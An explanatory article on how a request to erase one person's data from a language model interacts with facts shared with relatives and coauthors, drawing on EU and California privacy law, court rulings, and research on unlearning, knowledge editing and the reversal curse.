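# Forgetting One Person When a Language Model's Knowledge of Them Involves Others

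## What a request to be forgotten asks of a language model

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on one. Its developer trains it on a very large amount of text, much of it copied from the public web. Because that text mentions people, the model can often state where somebody comes from, whom they married and what they have published. In several jurisdictions, a person may ask the company behind the model to delete such information. Researchers in machine unlearning look for ways to do this by changing a trained model so that it no longer holds the information, without training it again from scratch. The request is harder to carry out, and even to interpret, when the information is also about someone else. For example, deleting the fact of a person's marriage or joint paper can also delete a fact about their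 spouse or co-authors.

The right to be forgotten came out of a dispute over search results. *Right to be Forgotten in the Era of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Finckenberg-Broman and colleagues, 2023) describes how Mario Costeja González searched for his name, found a newspaper notice that Google had indexed, and asked the newspaper and Google to remove his name. Both refused. In 2014 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in his favor against Google, and over the next five years the company processed more than 3.2 million removal requests.

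The EU then wrote the right into Article 17 of its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), titled *Right to erasure (‘right to be forgotten’)*. A person can have the controller, the body that decides why and how to process personal data, erase data "concerning him or her" without undue delay if at least one of several grounds applies. According to Ireland's Data Protection Commission in *The right to erasure (Articles 17 & 19 of the GDPR)*, these grounds include that the controller no longer needs the data for the original purpose, that the person has withdrawn consent and no other lawful basis exists, and that the processing was unlawful. The right has exceptions, including one for freedom of expression.

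California's version was narrower until recently. A business had to delete what it had collected from the consumer but not what it had obtained from third parties (CalPrivacy, *California Legislature Advances Bill to Strengthen Deletion Rights*, 2026). Senate Bill 923, which became law on 27 September 2026 (CalMatters, 2026) and takes effect on 1 January 2027, extends the right to all non-exempt personal information that a business has collected about the person. The change may affect makers of language models less than it appears to, even though they mostly gather text about people from third parties. Francis, Do and Gray note in *Do LLMs Contain Personal Information?* that training text often comes from publicly available information, which US privacy laws exempt.

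### How text becomes facts in a model

A language model is trained by correcting its predictions. Software splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. An algorithm then compares those probabilities with the token that actually follows and slightly adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make that token more likely. Suppose that many web pages contain some version of "Camila Flores and her husband, Xavier Ross". After enough corrections, the model gives "Xavier" a high probability after "Camila Flores's husband is". The marriage now affects the model's output, but no entry in any file records it. The weights that produce this answer also produce answers about grammar, chemistry and other people, and many pages have changed them.

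This is why a company cannot look up Camila's record in a trained model and delete it. The company can delete her record from the training data before training begins, since a dataset behaves much like a database. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) stresses that after training, nobody has a clean way to locate one training example in a model's weights and remove it.

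The training text is not a reliable guide to what a model holds, because the model may fail to memorize some of it and may produce information that was never there, by inferring it or making it up. Grasshoff, Hansen and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Models in the dark* that a controller has to examine the model itself, case by case. But the French data protection authority, CNIL, whose guidance they cite, thinks that controllers generally cannot currently identify a particular person within a model. Grasshoff and colleagues reasonably worry that companies could use this as a standing excuse to refuse requests.

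Tracing an answer back to the text behind it is also hard. Jha, Allouah and colleagues (2026) tried it with songs and books in *What to Forget in Unlearning?*. They searched one training corpus for the lyrics of "Never Gonna Give You Up" and found matching passages in at least 147 documents. Across their corpora and examples, the lyrics appeared in a computer program on GitHub, a newspaper report on a flash mob and a restaurant review that included the chorus in a passage about a sandwich. Some songs also overlap with older text, such as a recent song that quotes a poem from 1910. Lyrics have fixed wording, but a marriage can be described in any number of ways, so the search is probably harder for a well-known person. It may be short for a private person who appears on three web pages.

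### Camila Flores and the people around her

Suppose Camila Flores, the requester, asks an AI company to forget her. Xavier Ross is her husband, and Wyatt Ross is his son. These three names come from a research dataset of 100 fictitious people, 400 family relationships and 300 biographical facts, built for *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Wu, Yadav and colleagues, 2024). Camila's coauthor Dana Lee, their paper and Camila's birthplace were invented for this example.

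Wu and colleagues write each fact as a triple of subject, relation and object. A set of triples forms a knowledge graph, in which people and things are the nodes and relations are the links between them.

| Fact | As a triple | Whom it is about |
|---|---|---|
| Camila's birthplace is Tucson | (Camila Flores, birthplace, Tucson) | Camila |
| Camila's husband is Xavier | (Camila Flores, husband, Xavier Ross) | Camila and Xavier |
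| Wyatt's father is Xavier | (Wyatt Ross, father, Xavier Ross) | Wyatt and Xavier |
| Camila's child is Wyatt | (Camila Flores, child, Wyatt Ross) | Camila and Wyatt |
| Camila and Dana wrote a paper together | (Camila Flores, coauthor, Dana Lee) | Camila and Dana |
| Dana won a prize for that paper | (Dana Lee, won a prize for, the joint paper) | Dana, and indirectly Camila |

The birthplace is the only fact about Camila alone. The marriage, the two parent-and-child facts and the coauthorship are relational facts, which each link two people. Xavier, Wyatt and Dana are co-subjects, the other identifiable people these relational facts are about.

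Two rows are connected to Camila although neither triple contains her name. One records Dana's prize, which is Dana's achievement but was awarded for a paper whose only other author is Camila. The other records Wyatt's parentage. Combined with the fact of Camila's marriage, it makes Wyatt her child under the rules that Wu and colleagues use, which count a husband's child as the wife's too. In a real family, Wyatt might be a stepson. A company that searches its list of facts for "Camila Flores" will miss both rows. Whether it should have found them depends partly on a legal test for whose data a fact is.

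The graph describes what a model can state, but nothing inside the model needs to resemble it. It is useful for requests like Camila's because it separates facts that ordinary prose combines in a single sentence.

### A model that never saw the data

Researchers usually define success by comparison with a hypothetical model trained without the data to be forgotten. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) writes the original model's weights as $\theta = A(D)$, where $A$ is the training procedure and $D$ is the dataset. The deletion request identifies part of the dataset as the forget set, $D_f$, and the rest is the retain set, $D_r = D \setminus D_f$. Training from scratch on the retain set would give the reference weights $\theta_{-f} = A(D_r)$. An unlearning method starts from $\theta$ and produces new weights $\theta_u$, and the unlearning is exact if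 $\theta_u$ and $\theta_{-f}$ have the same probability distribution.

The definition compares distributions because training involves chance. The order of the training examples varies, for instance, so two runs on identical data end with different weights. Approximate unlearning requires only that the distributions be close in some specified sense. Most experiments on language models use the terms even more loosely, so that the forget set is whatever examples the method tries to remove and the retain set is whatever examples it tries to preserve.

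*TOFU* (Maini and Lipton, 2024), an early and widely used test, shows the ideal in its simplest form. It contains profiles of 200 fictitious authors, each made up of 20 questions and answers, and the task is to make a model behave as if it had never been trained on some of those profiles. None of the methods Maini and Lipton tried succeeded. Deciding what to delete was easy because each profile was about one author, but the facts about Camila are not grouped this way.

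A company could retrain the model without the person's data, which Bogen and colleagues note the field often calls the "gold standard". At the scale of current models, retraining is extremely expensive, and companies may receive thousands of requests. Legal opinion is divided on whether a person can insist on it. Grasshoff and colleagues quote one group of scholars who find a basis for full retraining in Article 17, and they quote CNIL as saying that a controller may in principle reject the request because of the cost.

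Cost is not the only problem. Even a company with unlimited money would have to decide what to leave out, and the definition offers no help with that. Imagine that the training data contain this short page about Xavier:

> Xavier Ross teaches chemistry at the local high school. He and his wife, Camila Flores, moved to the coast in 2019. His son Wyatt plays the cello.

The company could drop the whole page. If no other page covers the same ground, the retrained model won't have learned what Xavier teaches or what Wyatt plays, although neither asked for anything to be removed. Or the company could drop only the middle sentence, which would keep Xavier's job and Wyatt's cello playing on the page but remove the marriage and Xavier's move to the coast. Or it could cut only the words "Camila Flores", which would leave Xavier with an unnamed wife whose name the model may still learn from other pages.

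Each choice produces a model trained without "the deleted data", but the resulting models differ. The training data still shows that Xavier is married only if nothing but Camila's name was cut, and it no longer shows what Xavier teaches if the whole page was dropped. An unlearning method that matches one of these references exactly will fail when compared with another. If the units of $D$ are whole pages, the formula covers only the option of dropping the page. Cutting a sentence or a name replaces a page with an edited one, so the remaining data is no longer a subset of the original.

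Bogen and colleagues raise the same question about photographs. If someone asks a company to remove their images from a training set, should it remove only pictures of them alone, or also family photos and pictures where they are in the background? They see no obvious place to draw the line, which is one reason they distrust the gold standard as a measure. Facts about people are harder still, because a fact may come from records that nobody has identified. Xu and colleagues argue that in such cases the request needs an explicit target and reference for judging success, because "retrain without the data" supplies neither.

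*Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (Peleg, Singh and colleagues, 2026) includes every fact disjoint from the target in the retain set, so deciding what must be kept is the same as deciding what must be forgotten. Most facts in Camila's case are easy to sort. Unlearning should remove her birthplace without affecting Xavier's job. The dispute is over whether "Xavier is married" is disjoint from Camila, and a researcher who builds a test has to answer that, openly or by default, before running any method.

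A badly chosen forget set can make a model lose text that nobody asked it to forget. Jha and colleagues used keyword search to pick the text to unlearn for 50 works at a time, then ran the same unlearning algorithm on six models. The number of passages that the models could reproduce fell by about 21% on average for the requested works and by about 23% for works that nobody had asked to suppress. The passages came from lyrics and books, so the size of the effect may not carry over to facts about people. Still, the experiment shows that choosing what to forget is a substantive step in itself, which most tests skip by supplying the forget set.

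### Removing data, removing knowledge, stopping answers

Suppose Camila writes to a company, "Delete what you have on me." She could be asking for any of three things, and the company can do one without doing the others.

Camila may want her data out of the training set, perhaps because she objects to a company using text about her without permission. Bogen and colleagues point out that removing the data may be enough to address that complaint, but it does not guarantee anything about what the model will output. Their example is CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on openly licensed pictures. Those included people's own snapshots, some of them from Disney World, and the model can still draw Mickey Mouse. Similarly, a language model could still produce information about Camila if the company removed every page she had written but kept Xavier's page and the announcement of Dana's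 prize.

She may want the model to have no knowledge of her. That means changing the weights so that no one can draw the facts out by any route, including asking about her directly, asking who Xavier's wife is, or asking who wrote the paper with Dana. Researchers use the term "entity unlearning" for removing all of a model's knowledge of one person, not just a list of facts. Xu and colleagues caution that neither a change in the weights nor a refusal to answer proves that the removal succeeded.

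Or Camila may only want the model to stop telling people about her. A company can do that with an output filter, a check outside the weights that blocks certain answers. This is closest to what the European court required of search engines, which had to stop showing certain results but did not have to destroy the underlying pages. A drawback, which Francis and colleagues describe, is that the company has to keep enough information about Camila to recognize what to block.

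The law is unsettled on which of the three it requires, largely because regulators have disagreed about whether a model contains personal data. Hamburg's data protection authority argued in July 2024 that it does not, because training turns text into abstract numerical patterns. But the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national authorities, held later that year that personal data may remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters. Cleaning the training set and filtering the output could satisfy Article 17 if Hamburg is right, but under the Board's view a filter may leave the company holding the data it has agreed to erase.

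California amended its law in September 2024 to specify that personal information can exist in AI systems "capable of outputting personal information". That wording seems to cover the model itself, but a legislative analysis of the bill suggested that companies could comply in four ways: filtering inputs and outputs, leaving the person's information out of the training data, training the model further not to produce it, or editing the model's parameters directly. These methods would have very different results for Camila. A filter would leave the fact of her marriage in the model's weights and the facts about Xavier intact. Leaving her information out of the training data could mean leaving out Xavier's whole page.

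## When a fact about several people is one person's data

The right to erasure covers only data concerning the requester, so a company that receives Camila's request must work out which facts concern her. The GDPR's *Article 4 Definitions* defines personal data broadly, as "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person". Most of the difficulty in Camila's case comes from the words "relating to".

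### Content, purpose and result

The most detailed official guidance on those words is the Article 29 Working Party's *Opinion 4/2007 on the concept of personal data* (2007). It interprets the 1995 directive that the GDPR replaced, which used the same phrase. The Working Party, an independent advisory body, concluded that information relates to a person if it meets any one of three conditions. It meets the content condition if it is about the person, as a medical test result is about the patient. It meets the purpose condition if someone uses it, or is likely to use it, to evaluate the person, treat them in a certain way or influence their behavior. It meets the result condition if its use is likely to affect the person's rights and interests, even in a minor way.

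Information that seems to be about something else can still be a person's data because of its purpose or result. The value of a house is not personal data when it only illustrates prices in the district, but it is the owner's data when it determines the owner's tax. A taxi company may track its cars only to send the nearest one to each customer, but the tracking data also relate to the drivers because they show whether drivers speed and where they take breaks.

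Because one condition is enough, a piece of information can relate to several people at once, for different reasons. The Working Party gives the example of a drawing that a girl made of her family during a psychiatric test for a custody case. The drawing showed her mood and how she felt about her relatives, which made it her data. It also revealed something about her parents' behavior, so they might have a right to see it.

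The test applies to each item of information, not to a whole document. For example, the minutes of a meeting may record who attended and what each person said. In the Working Party's view, one participant's attendance and statements are not another participant's data, even if the other participant raised the topic. By the same reasoning, Camila's request would cover the part of Xavier's web page about the marriage and the couple's move, but not his teaching job or Wyatt's cello playing. A company that dropped the whole page would delete more than the request covers.

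Deleting only the name "Camila Flores" would probably remove too little. The Working Party considered a press article that discussed an old criminal case without naming anyone, and concluded that the people in it were still identifiable because readers could look up newspapers from the time. Similarly, "Xavier Ross's wife" refers to one woman, and an old wedding announcement would give her name.

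Information doesn't have to be true to be personal data. If a model generates a false claim that a man is Camila's second husband, the claim is her personal data, and it is also his if he is a real person.

### The examiner's comments in Nowak

The EU's highest court applied much the same test in a dispute over an exam. In autumn 2009, Peter Nowak, a trainee accountant in Ireland, failed an accounting exam for the fourth time. He challenged the result without success, and in May 2010 he asked the Institute of Chartered Accountants of Ireland for all the personal data it held about him. The institute sent 17 documents but withheld his exam script, saying it contained no personal data. Ireland's Data Protection Commissioner agreed and declined to investigate his complaint. Nowak lost in three Irish courts before the Supreme Court allowed his appeal to proceed and referred the question to the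 Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU).

In *Peter Nowak v Data Protection Commissioner* (2017), the CJEU held that information relates to a person if its "content, purpose or effect" links it to them. Nowak's exam answers were linked to him in all three ways. Their content reflected his knowledge and reasoning, and a handwritten script also showed his handwriting. The institute collected them to assess his professional abilities, and its use of them could affect his chance of entering the profession.

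The examiner's comments were Nowak's personal data because they recorded an assessment of his performance. They were also the examiner's personal data. The judges reasoned that the same information "may relate to a number of individuals" and be personal data for each of them, if each is identifiable. The exam questions were not Nowak's personal data.

The ruling is strong authority for treating Camila's marriage as both her data and Xavier's. Cormack (2023), in *Knowing me, knowing you*, describes the ruling as a rare explicit recognition that the same data can have more than one data subject, and calls such data "entangled". But as Cormack points out, it made no difference to the outcome that the comments were both Nowak's data and the examiner's. Nowak wanted to see the comments, and letting him do so did not deprive the examiner of anything.

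The judges suggested that once nobody can challenge an exam result, a candidate may have the right to have both the answers and the examiner's comments destroyed. They did not mention any need for the examiner's agreement, though they noted that EU law allows limits on these rights to protect other people. The omission is weak evidence that agreement is unnecessary, because nobody had asked the court about it and an examiner rarely has as much reason to keep old comments as Xavier has to keep a record of his marriage.

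### Spouses, relatives and contacts

A spouse's name can reveal more than it appears to. Lithuanian law required heads of publicly funded bodies to declare their private interests, and an ethics commission had to publish most of each declaration online, including details that named a spouse or partner. In 2022, the CJEU ruled in Case C-184/20 that publishing those names was not necessary to prevent corruption. The commission could instead refer to "a spouse" and list the spouse's relevant interests. The judges treated this change, which resembles cutting Camila's name from Xavier's page, as less intrusive, but they did not say it would make the spouse unidentifiable.

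Someone who learns the name of an official's spouse may be able to infer the sexual orientation of both people. The GDPR generally prohibits processing data about sexual orientation unless an exception applies, and the court also held that this protection covers information that reveals it only indirectly, through comparison or deduction. On that reasoning, "Camila's husband is Xavier" may be sensitive data about both of them, and a company could be wrong to treat it as an ordinary biographical detail about either.

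In S. and Marper v. the United Kingdom (2008), the European Court of Human Rights, which is not an EU court, considered whether police could keep the DNA and fingerprints of people who had not been convicted. The British government argued that a DNA profile was only a sequence of numbers. The judges answered that police could use profiles to look for genetic relationships, and that this capacity alone made keeping a profile an interference with private life. It didn't matter how often police searched for relatives, or that reading the numbers took a computer and expert knowledge.

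Gaughran v. the United Kingdom (2020) concerned a man convicted of drunk driving in Northern Ireland, whose DNA profile the police planned to keep indefinitely. The government compared this with the practice of countries that keep profiles until around the time of the person's death. The European Court of Human Rights rejected the comparison for DNA, because a profile kept after a person's death continues to affect that person's biological relatives.

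In *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014), the CJEU reviewed a directive that made telecom companies keep records of who had contacted whom, when and from where. The court found that these records could reveal a great deal about people's private lives, including their social relationships. The legal scholar Róisín Costello, whom Cormack cites, reads the ruling as also covering the private lives of the people a subscriber contacted. That is a sensible extension, but the court described the effect on "the persons whose data has been retained" and did not discuss contacts separately.

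These rulings make it hard to argue that a fact linking two people is only one person's data. But none of the rulings gave a spouse, relative or contact a say in whether someone else's data should be deleted.

### Whether a model's weights hold personal data

Even if a fact relates to a person, a company can argue that its model doesn't contain the fact in the legal sense. A sentence on a web page in the training set plainly counts as stored information, but European regulators have given conflicting answers about whether the weights of a trained model do.

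*Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024), by the Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information, makes the most developed argument that models store no personal data. The name "Mia Müller" enters a model as the tokens "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller", and training makes the model assign "ller" a higher probability than some other tokens after "Mü". The Commissioner regards this as a pattern in the German language, not as information about a woman called Mia. The paper contrasts these tokens with information that the CJEU has treated as personal data, such as exam answers and vehicle identification numbers, which point to a particular person or to something that belongs to one. Denmark's data protection authority had reached a similar conclusion in 2023, when it compared a model to a statistical report.

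The argument shows that a single token is not Mia's data, which was never really in doubt. The letters in a paper file aren't about anyone either until somebody reads them together. A model that makes "Xavier" likely after "Camila Flores's husband is" has learned something about two particular people that no general pattern of English would supply. The form of storage gives Hamburg's position little support. The Article 29 Working Party included information in binary code in its definition, and the human rights judges were not persuaded by the argument that a DNA profile was only numbers. A DNA profile does differ from a model's weights, though, because police create the profile to represent one person, whereas nobody assigns any of the weights to Camila.

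Hamburg also had to explain experiments in which researchers made models reproduce their training data. It replied that a match between a model's output and its training data may be a coincidence, that checking it requires access to the data, and that such attacks take expertise and money and may be illegal. Under EU law, a way of identifying people doesn't count if it is prohibited or would take disproportionate effort. Hamburg's reply is somewhat persuasive for attempts to extract an obscure passage. But asking a chatbot whom Camila married isn't an attack, and a model that repeatedly names the right man is unlikely to have done so by chance. The Article 29 Working Party also thought that the assessment should allow for technical progress over the whole period of storage, so an attack that is too expensive today may still count. Germany's federal commissioner, BfDI (2025), has since stated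 that language models can reproduce personal information from their training data verbatim.

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) concluded in its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) that a company cannot assume that a model trained on personal data is anonymous, and that national authorities should assess claims of anonymity case by case. Under the test given in slides that the board's secretariat presented at a webinar (EDPB, 2025), a model can be anonymous if it is very unlikely that anyone could extract the personal data used to create it, and very unlikely that anyone could obtain such data by querying it.

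That test applies to a model as a whole. A model that readily outputs facts about celebrities would fail it, even if it contained nothing about a private person like Camila. The company would still have to check for facts about her specifically.

*Language models with and without personal data*, by the Swiss law firm VISCHER, takes an intermediate position. It treats the prompt as the key that identifies a person, so whether a model holds personal data depends on whether anyone is reasonably likely to use that prompt in a given application. The same weights might then hold Camila's personal data in a public chatbot, where anyone can type her name, but not in a tool that only sorts invoices. This fits the legal test of identifiability well, but it would make a company's duties depend on how each of its customers uses the model.

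The Hamburg authority, the best-known regulator on its side of the dispute, may have given up its position. Pesch (2025) reports, second-hand from two independent sources, that it expressly did so at a hearing in Cologne on Meta's use of personal data to train AI.

The dispute largely determines whether Camila's request can affect what a model has learned about Xavier. Under the position that the Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information set out in 2024, she could demand erasure from a chatbot's inputs and outputs, and she would have rights over the training data during training. But the company could leave the fact of the marriage in the finished model for both spouses. The Commissioner also inferred that a company may lawfully use a model that another firm trained unlawfully, since the violation ends with the training.

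If the EDPB's test shows that a model holds Camila's data, a valid erasure request covers the weights. The company then has to try to remove the marriage from a model that also uses it to answer questions about Xavier. Grasshoff and colleagues see filters mainly as an emergency measure for cases where everything else would be disproportionate. The duty could also extend beyond one company, because a controller must tell recipients of the data about an erasure unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. If a developer has released its weights for anyone to download, there could be a very large number of recipients, most of them unknown.

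Some lawyers would apply the right only to a model's outputs, for practical reasons. Lokke Moerel, a law professor at Tilburg University, argues in an article for the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, that deleting text from training data doesn't change a model that is already trained, whereas blocking an answer protects the person sooner. That is a good reason for Camila to want a filter, but it doesn't settle whether the company still holds her data once the filter is in place.

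### A proposed change in Europe, and California's definition

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed narrowing the definition of personal data in a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. Under the proposal, information would not be personal data for an organization that has no means it is reasonably likely to use to identify the person, even if another organization could identify them. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, must both agree before the change can become law. In February 2026 the EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees the EU's own institutions, urged both bodies not to adopt it.

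The amendment would make little difference to Camila. It concerns who can identify a person, and a company whose chatbot prints the name "Camila Flores" would struggle to argue that it can't identify her. The amendment would not change the "relates to" test, so the marriage would still be both spouses' data. It could matter more to a firm that only stores copies of a model for others and never queries it.

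The California Consumer Privacy Act also defines personal information broadly, as information that relates to, describes, or could reasonably be linked with a particular consumer or household, directly or indirectly. This wording doesn't limit a fact to one consumer. Although the definition includes households, the Act exempts household data from deletion requests, so Camila would have to rely on the marriage being information about her as an individual.

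If the company learned of the marriage from a public record or a newspaper announcement, the exemption for publicly available information may limit her request more than the definition does. If no exemption applies, Senate Bill 923 could extend her deletion right to Xavier's page from January 2027.

### Sorting the six facts

The table applies the European test to each fact in Camila's case to show whose data it is, assuming the model holds them all. Whether Camila can have a fact erased also depends on the grounds and exceptions in Article 17.

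| Fact | Is it Camila's data? | Whose data is it besides? |
|---|---|---|
| Camila's birthplace is Tucson | Clearly | Nobody's |
| Camila's husband is Xavier | Yes, shared | Xavier's |
| Camila's child is Wyatt | Yes, shared | Wyatt's |
| Camila and Dana wrote a paper together | Yes, shared | Dana's |
| Wyatt's father is Xavier | Probably not, but it helps to reveal that she is a parent | Wyatt's and Xavier's |
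| Dana won a prize for the joint paper | Arguably, because it reflects on her work | Dana's |

Each shared fact is about Camila by its content, which is enough to make it her data, whichever name comes first. "Xavier's wife is Camila" is as much her data as "Camila's husband is Xavier", so a company that unlearned only one wording would have only partly fulfilled the request.

Wyatt's parentage is a harder case because it reveals something about Camila only to someone who also knows of her marriage. The CJEU's ruling on the Lithuanian declarations does not establish that her request covers it. The judges considered what readers could deduce, but they were deciding whether information was sensitive. They did not hold that a fact about other people becomes someone's data whenever it can help a reader deduce something about that person. Such a rule would cover almost everything known about a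 person's relatives.

Purpose and result could still connect the parentage to Camila in a particular case. An employer who asks a chatbot about Xavier's family to find out whether Camila has children is using the fact to evaluate her. But unlike a taxi company, which knows what its tracking system is for, the maker of a chatbot can't foresee who will ask about the Ross family or why. So it seems better to classify the parentage by its content, as data about Wyatt and Xavier, and to deal separately with what people can infer from it.

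Camila has a better claim to the fact about the prize. The prize is an assessment of a paper she helped write, much as the examiner's comments were an assessment of Nowak's answers. The triple names only Dana, but anyone can look up the paper's authors, so Camila is identifiable. If the fact is therefore her data, a request from Camila covers an achievement that Dana may want people to know about.

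## How models store linked facts and what happens when one is edited

If Camila's marriage is her data and the model stores it, the company may have to change the model's weights. Much of what researchers know about changing a single fact comes from knowledge editing, the study of how to correct errors and update old facts without retraining. An edit replaces the object of a triple, for example by turning (Camila Flores, husband, Xavier Ross) into (Camila Flores, husband, Martin Hale), where Martin is an invented second husband. A deletion has no new object to put in Xavier's place, so the editing experiments apply only partly to Camila's request, but they are still useful evidence of how a model stores facts that link people.

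### How a model recalls a triple

Most current language models are transformers, networks that process text in a series of layers. At every layer, each token has a hidden state, a long list of numbers that represents the token in its context. Two kinds of component add to this state. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) transforms the token's own state. For layer $l$,

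$$h^{(l)} = h^{(l-1)} + a^{(l)} + m^{(l)}$$

where $h$ is the hidden state, $a$ is what attention adds and $m$ is what the MLP adds.

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), Meng, Bau and colleagues looked for where in this process a fact appears. They gave GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and recorded every hidden state. Then they ran each prompt again with random noise added to the subject's name, which made the right answer less likely. In a third run, they kept the noise but restored one hidden state from the first run to see how much of the right answer's probability came back.

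Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single state in layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 points. The MLPs mattered most there, with a peak effect of 6.6 points against 1.6 for attention. Together with later work by the same group, this suggests that a model completes "Camila Flores's husband is" roughly as follows:

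1. Attention in the early layers combines "Camila" and "Flores" into one state at the last token of her name.
2. MLPs in the middle layers take that state as input and add properties of Camila to it.
3. Attention in the later layers copies the relevant information to the end of the prompt, where the model produces "Xavier".

The state at the end of Camila's name depends only on the text up to that point. If the name comes first, the state is the same whether the rest of the sentence is about her husband or her birthplace. The middle layers therefore have to supply many of her properties at once, which makes it hard to change one without changing the others.

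### Rewriting one fact, or thousands

Meng and colleagues used this account to build an editor called Rank-One Model Editing (ROME). ROME treats one weight matrix $W$ in a middle-layer MLP as a lookup table. The key $k$ is a vector that represents a subject, and the value $v = Wk$ is a vector that represents the information the model retrieves about that subject.

To change Camila's husband to Martin, ROME first computes her key $k_*$ by averaging over short texts that end in her name. It then searches for a value $v_*$ that makes "Martin Hale" the likely answer to the question about her husband. The search includes a penalty for changing how the model continues "Camila Flores is a", so that the rest of what it holds about her stays roughly the same. Finally, ROME changes the matrix. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) writes this last step in its simplest form, as the old weights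 plus one column vector times one row vector:

$$W' = W + u\,w^\top, \qquad w = C^{-1}k_*, \qquad u = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{w^\top k_*}$$

Here $C$ summarizes the keys found in a sample of Wikipedia text. Multiplying the new matrix by Camila's key gives exactly $v_*$. For any other key $k$, the output changes by $u\,(w^\top k)$, so the side effect depends on how much that key overlaps with hers. $C$ helps keep the overlap small for most other subjects, but a question about Camila's own birthplace uses nearly the same key as the edit, so only the penalty in the search for $v_*$ protects that fact.

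ROME produced the new answer for 99.8% of edits on a standard question-answering test, but a successful edit does not prove that the fact was stored in the edited layer. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) reports differences between where this kind of tracing locates facts and where editing works. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* describes how to identify the edited layer and relation from the changed weights, so someone who downloaded a model might learn that its developer had altered a fact about a marriage.

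A company with thousands of requests needs to make many changes at once. Meng, Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, extended ROME into MEMIT, which *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (2026) still treats as the representative method of its kind. MEMIT spreads each change over several layers, such as layers 3 to 8 in the 6-billion-weight model GPT-J. In each layer it adds

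$$\Delta = R K_1^\top \left(C_0 + K_1 K_1^\top\right)^{-1}$$

to the weights. The columns of $K_1$ are the keys of all the subjects to edit, and the columns of $R$ are the differences between the values the editor wants and those the old weights give. $C_0$ stands for everything the layer already stores. Making it larger protects old facts at the expense of new ones.

After 10,000 MEMIT edits to GPT-J, the model gave the new answer 96.7% of the time, and its accuracy on unrelated facts fell only from 27.0% to 26.6%. When the researchers used ROME to edit the same facts one after another, the model gave the new answer 21.0% of the time, and its accuracy on unrelated facts fell to 0.9%. MEMIT also does worse when edits arrive one at a time, as erasure requests would. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) found that accuracy on neighboring facts declined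 continuously as MEMIT edits accumulated.

Both editors look up a fact by its subject, so each edit handles only one direction of a relation. The MEMIT paper notes that "Tim Cook is the CEO of Apple" and "The CEO of Apple is Tim Cook" need separate edits. Editing the fact of who Camila's husband is changes what the model produces from her name but may not change what it produces from Xavier's.

### The reversal curse

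A model may learn a relation in only one direction. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, trained GPT-3 on invented sentences such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'" and questioned it in both orders. When the description came first in both the training text and the question, the largest model gave the right name 96.7% of the time. When the question reversed the training order, accuracy was close to zero, and the correct name was no more probable than a random one.

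Next-word training explains much of this, since the sentence "Camila Flores's husband is Xavier Ross" never requires the model to predict "Camila" from "Xavier". A model can easily reverse the sentence when it is in the prompt, so the problem is with facts learned in training, not with logic in general.

Berglund and colleagues also tested real families. They asked GPT-4 for the parents of 1,000 celebrities, and it named a parent 79% of the time. For example, it named Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother. They then asked for the child of each parent in the resulting 1,573 pairs. GPT-4 succeeded in only 33% of cases, even though they counted one right answer in ten attempts as a success.

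Some of those failures may have been refusals. OpenAI had trained GPT-4 not to reveal information about individuals, and when a writer for The Decoder asked it about Pfeiffer's son, it refused on privacy grounds. But Berglund and colleagues found a similar gap in Meta's Llama-1 models, which had no such training, so refusals cannot fully explain the gap.

Later models show a much smaller gap between recalling a fact in the direction it was written and recalling it in reverse. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, first checking whether a model could complete each fact in its original context and then asking about it in both directions. Among the facts that GPT-5 could complete, it answered 82.9% of questions in the direction of the source text and 74% in reverse. When it could reason before answering, the gap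 shrank from 9 points to 2.

In multiple-choice tests, the models recognized reverse answers about as well as direct ones, or better. Calderon and colleagues conclude that the models store the association in both directions but have trouble recalling it in one. Another possible explanation is that a model given "Camila Flores" among four options starts from her name and recalls her husband in the direction it learned. Wikipedia facts about well-known subjects also probably appear in both orders somewhere in the training data.

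Controlled experiments suggest that a model stores a fact and its reverse separately. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) found that ordinary next-word training gave near-zero accuracy on reversed facts. Training models to fill in hidden words worked better. On facts about invented celebrities, it raised reverse accuracy to 45% for a version of Google's Gemma 3 and 86.4% for BERT, an older type of model. But accuracy fell back to zero if they never hid the name that came first in the sentence. Even in the successful models, the internal states for a fact and its reverse remained far apart, as if they were two entries. This evidence is indirect, and the researchers could not rule out a more complicated link between the two.

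Other work also suggests that word order is the main cause. In *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026), training on both orders largely removed the failures, and the models did not seem to misunderstand inverse relations. In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) raised a small model's success rate on reversals from near zero to 50% by changing its training data. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) notes that a reversal also has to be valid. The inverse of "Camila's husband is Xavier" is "Xavier's wife is Camila", and swapping only the names would make the sentence false.

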